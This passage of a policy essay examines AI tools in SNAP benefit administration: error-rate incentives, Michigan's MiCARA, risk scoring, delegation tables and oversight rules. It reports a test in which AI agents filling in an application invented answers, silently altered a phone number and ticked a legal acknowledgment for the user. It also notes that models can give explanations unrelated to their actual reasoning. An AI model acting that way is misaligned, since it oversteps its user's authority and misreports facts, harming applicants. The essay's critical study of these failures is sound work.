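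But states can also reduce errors by making benefits harder to get. The number of households on SNAP fell 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, while unemployment rose slightly (Corinth 2026, *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing*). The work requirements and new limits on refugees probably explain some of this. They are less likely to explain the drop in Arizona, where the caseload fell by about a quarter between July and November 2025. It fell 26.3% among children and 24.5% among adults, even though the time limit Congress had expanded applies to adults.

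States also have less money for staff because the federal share of SNAP administrative costs fell from 50% to 25% in October 2026, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026). This makes it easier to sell them software marketed as a way to find errors without hiring more caseworkers.

### A tool tuned to the rate

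Suppose the state in Plata-Nino's example, with its $10 million in benefits and $600,000 in errors, tries two screening tools. Tool A stops $200,000 in payments to ineligible households but leads staff to refuse 200 eligible households, which lose $300 each. Tool B stops $150,000 in payments to ineligible households and leads to no wrongful refusals.

| | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
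| Wrong payments | $600,000 | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| Benefits wrongly refused | $0 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Payment error rate | 6.0% | 4.1% | 4.6% |

A state that compared the tools by the official rate would buy Tool A, even though its errors add up to more money. Using that rate amounts to setting the harm of a wrongful refusal at zero in the threshold formula for acting on a flag. Refusing a flagged claim would then look worthwhile even if the flag were almost certainly false.

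A state can improve its error rate by losing eligible households. The restaurant cook's pay changes every week, and Plata-Nino notes that fluctuating earnings make payment errors much more likely. If her $300 monthly benefit is typically off by $40, the error is 13%. If a state with an error rate of exactly 10% and $10 million in monthly benefits lost 1,000 households like hers, its rate would fall to 9.9%, and its share of benefit costs would drop from 15% to 10%. This can happen without any official intending it, because extra interviews and requests for payslips are hardest on people with irregular hours.

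The incentive does help claimants in two ways. A dollar of underpayment counts as much as a dollar of overpayment, so a state has a reason to find households it is underpaying. And catching an overpayment before the money goes out spares the household a debt. Agencies caused more than half of SNAP overpayments in fiscal 2023, and states try to recover those too.

### Michigan's case reader

Michigan's health department uses the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies in a SNAP file before a worker approves it. MiCARA runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The department also uses software that scans payslips and enters the figures for staff to check.

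David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that staff could review relatively few cases by hand, but that with the tool the department had completed 17,500 reviews in three months. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, he also said the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 case reads. Blake instead compares the $150,000 with all 17,500 reviews. The tool found about $100 in potential errors per review by Knezek's account and less than $9 by Blake's.

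Both accounts call the errors "potential", and the state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly. Suppose it flagged 1,500 files. The $150,000 would be compatible with 300 wrong flags or with 1,200, each of which would have meant unnecessary questions for a household. To judge the tool, an outsider would need to know how many flags staff confirmed, how many of the confirmed errors were underpayments and how long flagged applicants waited.

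The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan requested records about the tool after Knezek's testimony. Phil Mayer, a staff attorney, wanted evidence that it works, including on complicated applications and applications from people whose first language isn't English. He also asked whether the state had obtained federal approval, which USDA requires for anything in SNAP that uses AI. Mayer was especially worried because the state has an incentive to wrongly deny benefits.

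The department says eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision and that it does not use public-facing generative AI to process cases. It tells applicants that it may verify their information through data matching and review, but an applicant could read that without realizing that AI will examine her file.

### Other tools in use or on order

Nevada spent about $1 million on a tool from the software company SAS that gives each potential error in the SNAP caseload a risk score, so that workers can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. SAS reported that the tool helped caseworkers identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. If the overpayments were real and would have continued, the savings would cover the tool's cost in about eight months, though most of them would go to the federal government. Nevada says the tool has not led to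 wrongful denials or delays. Checking that claim would require following up with people who lost benefits after the tool flagged their cases.

West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. SAS cites the cost-sharing rule in marketing it, saying that what states once considered a "nice-to-have" is now a "must-have". Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce the state's error rate. Seven members of Congress from Florida objected in August that the technology was "relatively unproven". Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems states are buying untested.

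New York City is trying to lower its error rate by using AI to find mismatches in calculations before someone processes a case, according to ArcaMax. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing its own model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review.

Other tools are meant to help claimants or caseworkers rather than reduce the error rate. Axios reports that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. Code for America is building an assistant with Anthropic that lets a caseworker ask, for example, how a change in a client's income affects the benefit. According to Government Executive (2026), it answers in plain language, cites its sources and suggests next steps. A wrong answer could lead to a wrongful payment or refusal, but the caseworker may catch it by checking the cited sources.

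A state could also run a case reader like Michigan's on refusals before sending the letters. Since about one in six adverse decisions is wrong, it would probably find many mistakes. But this would not lower the state's payment error rate, and the state would have to pay for the work.

### Which systems decide?

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their AI tools assist caseworkers and do not decide who gets benefits. Some older programs that follow fixed rules do decide, or come close to it.

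| System | What the software does alone | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| MiCARA in Michigan | Flags possible errors in a file | Approves or refuses the claim |
| SAS in Nevada | Scores cases by risk of error | Checks and corrects the case |
| Code for America's assistant | Answers a policy question | Decides the case |
| Illinois's bot | Processes a periodic report when nothing has changed | Handles reports with changes |
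| Texas's bot | Starts a cut-off after a perfect match with a death record | Deals with any objection |
| Missouri's software, as the court described it | Refused applications that had no interview after 30 days | Conducted the interviews |

The two systems at the bottom can take benefits away and, like Robodebt, neither needs AI.

The AI tools do determine by themselves whose file gets a second look. A caseworker can overrule a flag but will probably never see the files that the software did not flag. A flagged applicant may have to find more documents or wait longer, even if the caseworker eventually approves the claim. Whether "assist" accurately describes the tools depends on how often caseworkers disagree with them, which Colorado's trial measured only for drafting questions.

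### AI agents on the applicant's side

Applicants can use AI too, and it might help with some of the failures that the payment error rate leaves out, such as unfinished applications. *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes a test by Propel, a company whose app helps people manage SNAP benefits. Staff asked both ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, consumer products that can operate a web browser, to fill in the online application in California and Florida. They used new accounts with no stored information about the user, wrote short, plain requests and never submitted a form.

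The invented applicant, Jane Smith, was single, lived alone, had no income and paid her $1,000 rent out of savings. Claude at first declined to apply for her but agreed to help fill in the form. ChatGPT began at once, then stopped to ask whether she wanted to sign in. Both found the right website and program, even though the request said "food stamps", a phrase neither site uses. Both also continued past the minimum application, which needs only a name, an address and a signature to start the state's 30-day deadline.

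Both agents correctly entered most of the nine facts they were given, but they handled gaps and mistakes badly. The phone number in the request had one digit too many. ChatGPT missed the error and cut the number to ten digits, while Claude noticed it and did the same without asking. Neither had a Social Security number to enter, so ChatGPT wrote that the applicant didn't have one, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one. Both chose paperless communication for her and ticked a box confirming that she had read a legal statement.

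Each of these could make a real applicant lose her benefits. If her phone number is wrong, the state's call about the interview goes to a stranger, and the state may then refuse her for missing the interview. If she rarely checks her email, she may never see a paperless notice, as happened to many people accused of fraud in Michigan.

The agents also had trouble with the websites. Claude made the Florida page freeze and could not upload a bank statement, but it detected that the statement's balance differed from the one in the application. ChatGPT uploaded the statement without mentioning the difference. Neither finished an application within an hour without help.

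Propel calls the test exploratory. It covered two products and one simple household, so it can't show how often agents fail. Newer agents probably navigate these websites better, but that alone won't stop them from guessing. An agent that fills in a whole form quickly and invents two answers may be more dangerous than one that gets stuck on a menu, because the user has less reason to check the form.

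### Who answers for what an agent enters?

If an agent fills in a form wrongly, the cook signs it, and the state overpays her, she will probably have to repay the money. An honest mistake isn't fraud, but she would have to explain why she signed a form that contained a false answer and recorded that she had read the terms.

Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* points out that AI agents can't incur liability under current US law, and compares three roles people already play in helping applicants. Assisters, such as SNAP outreach workers, explain the program and help prepare the application without legal liability. Preparers, such as paid tax preparers, are liable for what they submit. Representatives act in the applicant's place and take on the legal risk. Propel concludes that AI agents should act as assisters.

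The software company Intuit tried the third role in 2015. Its TurboTax program offered to apply for SNAP for people doing their taxes, named Intuit as their authorized representative and faxed the applications to the states. Some applications contained only special characters and symbols. USDA issued emergency guidance, and Intuit closed the service by January 30, leaving many families unsure of their status.

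Propel proposes that agents never tick a legal acknowledgment unless the user sees the full text, and that users get to review every answer that could affect their eligibility or benefit. It also proposes that users keep access to their own accounts and be able to block the agent's access. These proposals are sensible, but SNAP applications often exceed 20 pages, and someone checking a neatly completed form is as likely as a caseworker to accept what the software wrote. It would help if the agent listed the answers it had guessed separately. In Propel's test, that list would have included the Social Security number.

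Propel also wants applications to show when an AI agent helped, so that states can see whether they refuse these applicants more often. That would be useful, but a state that scores claims for risk could also feed the label into its model. If early agents made many mistakes, the model would learn to give labelled claims higher risk scores, and people who used an agent because they were ill or struggled with written English would face more checks than other applicants.

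## Which decisions should an agency let an AI agent take?

An AI agent could handle the restaurant cook's entire recertification. It could answer her questions, ask for her payslips, work out her income, renew or end her benefits, and bill her for any overpayment. An agency can delegate these tasks one at a time, starting with those where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo.

### From answering questions to collecting debts

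| Task | What a mistake does to the cook | Can the agency undo it? | Evidence that would justify delegating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | She gets the wrong deadline | Yes, if she asks again | Policy staff find few mistakes in a sample of answers |
| Collect documents | She hunts for a payslip nobody needs | Yes | Applicants finish the process at least as often as with staff |
| Draft letters | A caseworker may sign a faulty letter | Yes, until it goes out | Blind reviewers rate the drafts well, and staff catch planted mistakes |
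| Approve | The state may ask for the money back | Yes, by writing off the debt | Random rechecks find no more overpayments than with staff |
| Flag | She answers extra questions and waits | Mostly | Enough flags are right in every group of claimants |
| Suspend | She has no grocery money until she proves her case | Partly, with back payment | Notices reach people, and few of those suspended turn out to qualify |
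| End | She must appeal or reapply | Partly, and some people never return | Households lose fewer months of benefits than with staff |
| Accuse | She is branded a cheat and may lose the right to claim | Hardly | None |
| Collect | The state takes her tax refund or wages | Hardly, once she has missed the rent | A person has confirmed the debt, and a cap limits each deduction |

A wrong answer to a question can do more harm than its place in the table suggests. If a chatbot tells the cook that she earns too much, she may never apply, and there will be no record of the mistake. USDA (2024) warned of this in a framework for states that use AI in nutrition programs. An agency could look for such mistakes by having staff pose as made-up applicants and ask questions they already know the answers to.

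The worse a mistake would be, the more cases the agency has to check before it delegates. Under the illustrative thresholds used earlier, at least 83% of cut-offs and 98% of fraud accusations had to be right. If staff rechecked 17 randomly chosen cut-offs and found no mistakes, the agency could be 95% confident that it met the first threshold. To be as confident about the second, staff would have to recheck 149 randomly chosen accusations and find no mistakes, or about 240 if they found one. The agency would also have to repeat the check for any group that might differ, as Northern Ireland's claimants did in Britain's Child Benefit checks.

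Only a person should decide to accuse someone of fraud, even if an agent passed that test. Fraud depends on what a person meant, and the accused should be able to explain that to someone who can change the result. The damage from an accusation is also hard to reverse. More than 1,000 of the people accused by Michigan's fraud software declared bankruptcy because they couldn't pay, according to Michigan Public. An agent could still gather evidence for an investigator, including evidence in the claimant's favor.

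### What a more capable agent changes

A capable agent could have asked the Michigan roofer's employer for the date of the last shift, or read a layoff letter. It could have asked a South African grant applicant whether a deposit was a loan. It could also tell the cook, in her home language, which payslips it used and how it reached its figure. These abilities would be large improvements, because much of the harm in these cases came from systems that could not ask a question or understand the reply.

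In an office with 500 caseworkers, each will misread different things, whereas one agent makes the same mistake in every similar file. A shared mistake has one advantage, because staff who find it once can search for every other case it affected. But it affects many people at once, and because their circumstances are similar, they may share an employer, food bank or legal aid office.

A system that writes clear explanations can also be more misleading when it is wrong. If the cook's letter gives "income" as the reason and no amount, she knows something is missing. If it politely explains that she earned $2,900 in March and cites the correct rule, but is wrong about the payslip, she may believe it and not appeal. A language model can also write a reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. An agency could reduce this risk by having the model read the documents, using a fixed-rule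 engine for the calculation, and printing the reasons from the engine's record.

Staff are also likely to check a better agent less carefully. USDA recommended that agencies watch how staff work under real conditions, and stop using the AI if staff accept its output without proper scrutiny. It also recommended training staff to calculate benefits without the tool, a skill they will need most if the agency has to switch the agent off.

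### A more accurate system that does more harm

Suppose a state recertifies a million households a year. Its staff wrongly end benefits for 30,000 of them, spread evenly over the year, and an office that can repair 2,500 cases a month restores each household's benefits within a month. The state replaces the staff with an agent that wrongly ends benefits for only 10,000 households a year, and halves the repair office's capacity to save money. Then a software update makes the agent misread one payroll company's payslips, and all 10,000 mistakes happen at about the same time. The smaller office needs eight months to repair them, so the average household waits four months.

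| | Staff | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly cut off | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Average time to repair | 1 month | 4 months |
| Household-months without benefits | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Benefits withheld, at $300 a month | $9 million | $12 million |

The agent makes a third as many mistakes as the staff but does more harm. The difference in harm is larger for households with few savings. In the earlier example, the cook was $50 short after one month without benefits and $950 short after four. If every affected household were like hers, the total shortfall would be $1.5 million under the staff and $9.5 million under the agent.

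The state could have avoided this by keeping its repair office. At 2,500 repairs a month, the average wait would have been two months and the total wait 20,000 household-months, better than the staff managed.

The comparison also assumes that every household gets its benefits back. Suppose that 10% of the households in each case stay off the program for a year because they never appeal or reapply. The staff's mistakes then lead to 63,000 lost household-months of benefits and the agent's to 48,000, so the agent now does better. The losses are equal if 4% stay off. An agency choosing between them therefore needs to know how often each is wrong, how long repairs take and how many households never return.

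### Software that may approve but never refuse

One proposal is to let software grant or renew benefits when it finds that a household qualifies, and to send every other case to a person. Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico already do this for periodic reports that show no change, according to USDA.

If software can approve claims but only a person can refuse them, the software's mistakes mostly give people money they aren't due, instead of taking away money they need. Staff also get more time for difficult cases. If they spend 30 minutes on each of a million recertifications, and software approves 700,000, the same staff have 100 minutes for each of the rest. Dedyaev also points out that a frontline official can soften a rule in an individual case, while softening a rule written into a system means redesigning it. For this to work, "approve" can't include approving a smaller amount, because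 that is a partial refusal.

The main objection is that wrongful approvals may turn into debts. If the agent gives the cook $100 a month too much, she owes $1,200 after a year, even though the state made the mistake. Lawmakers could write off overpayments caused by the agency's own software if the household reported its circumstances truthfully. States would still have a financial reason to dislike the policy because of the payment error rate.

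An approve-only rule can also cause delay. People the software can't approve must wait for a caseworker, and they are likely to be those with irregular pay, unusual households or missing papers. If their benefits lapse while they wait, they have in effect been refused. The rule should therefore keep paying current recipients until a person decides. SNAP benefits now stop when the certification period ends, so this would require a change in the rules.

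Caseworkers are also inconsistent, so two households in the same position may get different answers. They may suspect a household simply because the software did not approve it. Suppose 50,000 of the million households no longer qualify, and the software mistakenly approves 5,000 of them. The 300,000 files left for staff would then include 45,000 ineligible households, or 15%, so a caseworker who assumed every household was ineligible would be wrong 85% of the time. The agency could weaken this suspicion by mixing in files that the software would have approved, much as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions mixes in random ones.

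Finally, dishonest applicants could learn what the software approves and make up claims to match. Random rechecks of approvals would catch some of them. The risk is greatest with new claims in an emergency, like those American unemployment offices received during the pandemic. It is much smaller at renewal, when the agency already knows who the household is, so renewals are the best place to start automating approvals.

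### Rules that apply now

Federal law gives U.S. states little room to let an AI agent deny SNAP benefits. According to USDA, states must use civil servants hired under a merit system to interview households, determine eligibility and benefit levels, and make changes that may affect either. Other workers may enter data without federal approval only in fields that cannot affect a household's eligibility or benefit. Since a contractor's employee may not decide a case, a contractor's AI agent probably may not either.

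The law may become less restrictive. In March 2025 the federal personnel office told states that they could choose their own staffing methods where no other law prescribes them, and USDA is reviewing how that affects SNAP. A state that wants to use technology in a way that conflicts with the SNAP statute can already apply for a demonstration project, which must include a robust evaluation and must not raise costs. A state that applies to use any AI in SNAP must also describe how it will limit bias and monitor accuracy.

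USDA's 2024 framework was more explicit. It said AI systems "should not directly make adverse decisions" such as denying, reducing or ending benefits. It also recommended that a trained person with authority to change the result validate each of these decisions, and watching a batch of cases run through the system would not count. But these were only recommendations, written under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. They also excluded software that only follows rules written by people, so they would not have covered Missouri's automatic refusals. Some states have their own limits, such as Michigan's ban on fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

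The European Union's AI Act doesn't forbid an agent to refuse benefits, although data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. The Act classes many benefit systems as high-risk because claimants typically depend on the benefits and are vulnerable in their dealings with the authorities, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58* explains. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a system that recommends a decision, ranks applications or flags them for investigation is high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. So is a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular applicant. The strict rules generally don't apply to software that translates an application, or that summarizes medical reports for a caseworker who must review them. These classifications could change, because the Commission's fuller guidelines were still a draft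 in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an agency that uses a high-risk system must:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell people that the system is helping to decide their case
- use only systems registered in an EU database
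- suspend the system, and inform the supplier and regulator, if it has reason to think the system poses a risk

Before first use, a public body must also assess who could be harmed, how, and what it would do about it, including how it would handle complaints. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article that requires this and another that agencies could easily overlook. Under the second article, an agency that turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider, with the supplier's duties as well as its own. A benefits office that used an ordinary commercial agent to judge claims would probably be in that position.

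These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards were late. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use before 2 December 2027, unless the design changes significantly. An agency that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

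### Vet it, pilot it or try it

Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who challenged Arkansas's home-care algorithm, told Axios that officials should either vet these systems properly or run their programs with simpler technology. He found during the case that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. His demand is modest, since a state could make that projection by running the new formula on its existing files. Los Angeles County went much further by submitting its homelessness prevention system to an independent experiment, according to Dedyaev.

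Amanda Renteria, who runs Code for America, recommends trying a system in small counties before using it statewide, and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. This would catch a disaster like Indiana's early but miss smaller harms. Suppose a county recertifies 500 households a quarter and 100 normally leave the program. An agent that wrongly ended benefits for another 1% of households would raise that to 105, but the number commonly varies by nine in either direction by chance. Across a state with 250,000 recertifications a quarter, the same error rate would raise the number from 50,000 to 52,500, which chance could not explain. The state should therefore recheck individual cases during the pilot, as well as counting how many households leave, and keep monitoring after the system expands.

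Others would move faster because the present system already denies one in three SNAP applicants for not completing the process, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Michael Ryan, a finance writer quoted by Blake, expects AI to catch paperwork mistakes earlier and reduce delays, as long as a person can quickly fix the software's errors. This is a strong argument against comparing AI with a perfect office. It supports trying an agent on questions, documents and renewals, where it could help more people finish the process. It doesn't support letting an agent end benefits, because caseworkers' mistakes aren't evidence that an agent would make fewer.

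De Liban's and Renteria's positions are compatible if the agency vets the agent first and runs the pilot as the last stage of vetting. The agent would then be judged against current decisions, whose standard is low. An agency that waited for a flawless agent would allow wrongful refusals that it could have prevented.

### When to stop, what to repay and what to publish

Dedyaev found that it takes a lawsuit, a ban or a scandal to loosen a system that has become an instrument of control, which is a reason for an agency to decide in advance when it will suspend an AI agent. Suppose that in trials 3% of the agent's decisions to end benefits were wrong. Once the agent is in use, staff recheck 200 of these decisions at random each week. They expect about six mistakes, and the agency suspends the agent if they find 12 or more. If the error rate stayed at 3%, chance alone would cause a suspension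 about once a year. If the rate doubled to 6%, the agency would have about a 95% chance of suspending the agent within a month, and at 10% it would almost certainly do so in the first week.

A false alarm means some days of manual work, which is far less harmful than wrongly ending benefits in 10,000 cases. The agency still needs to be able to handle that work. USDA's framework recommended that staff be able to disable an AI function through a setting, without new programming, and know how to work without it. SNAP's ten days' notice before a cut during the certification period also gives staff time to recheck a decision before the household loses money.

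When an agency finds a wrongful decision, it could repay the household without waiting for a claim and add a fixed sum for each month the mistake lasted. Back payment alone, which SNAP already requires, doesn't cover late fees. At $50 a month, the state would pay $2 million in compensation for the agent's errors in the earlier comparison and $1.5 million for the staff's. The state's accounts would then show which system did more harm, and the state would have a reason to keep its repair office. A small fixed sum would sometimes overpay people who lost nothing, but it avoids the individual assessments that have kept Dutch parents waiting for years.

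Having to pay compensation also gives an agency a reason not to look for its mistakes, so someone outside it should choose the cases to recheck and publish the results. USDA suggested that programs might require states to publish the number, speed and outcome of appeals against AI-informed decisions, but random rechecks would show more. A useful quarterly report would give, separately for the agent and for staff, the share of refusals and terminations that were wrong, the time taken to correct them and the number of households that never returned.

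A proposed federal reporting change could supply part of the baseline. According to PolicyRisk (2026), USDA proposed in January that states report data on major SNAP changes from the quarter before a change until a year after full implementation, with separate figures for households with elderly or disabled members and extra data on automation. A state might try to lower its published rate of wrongful refusals by leaving difficult applications undecided, so the report should also include how many people are still waiting and for how long.
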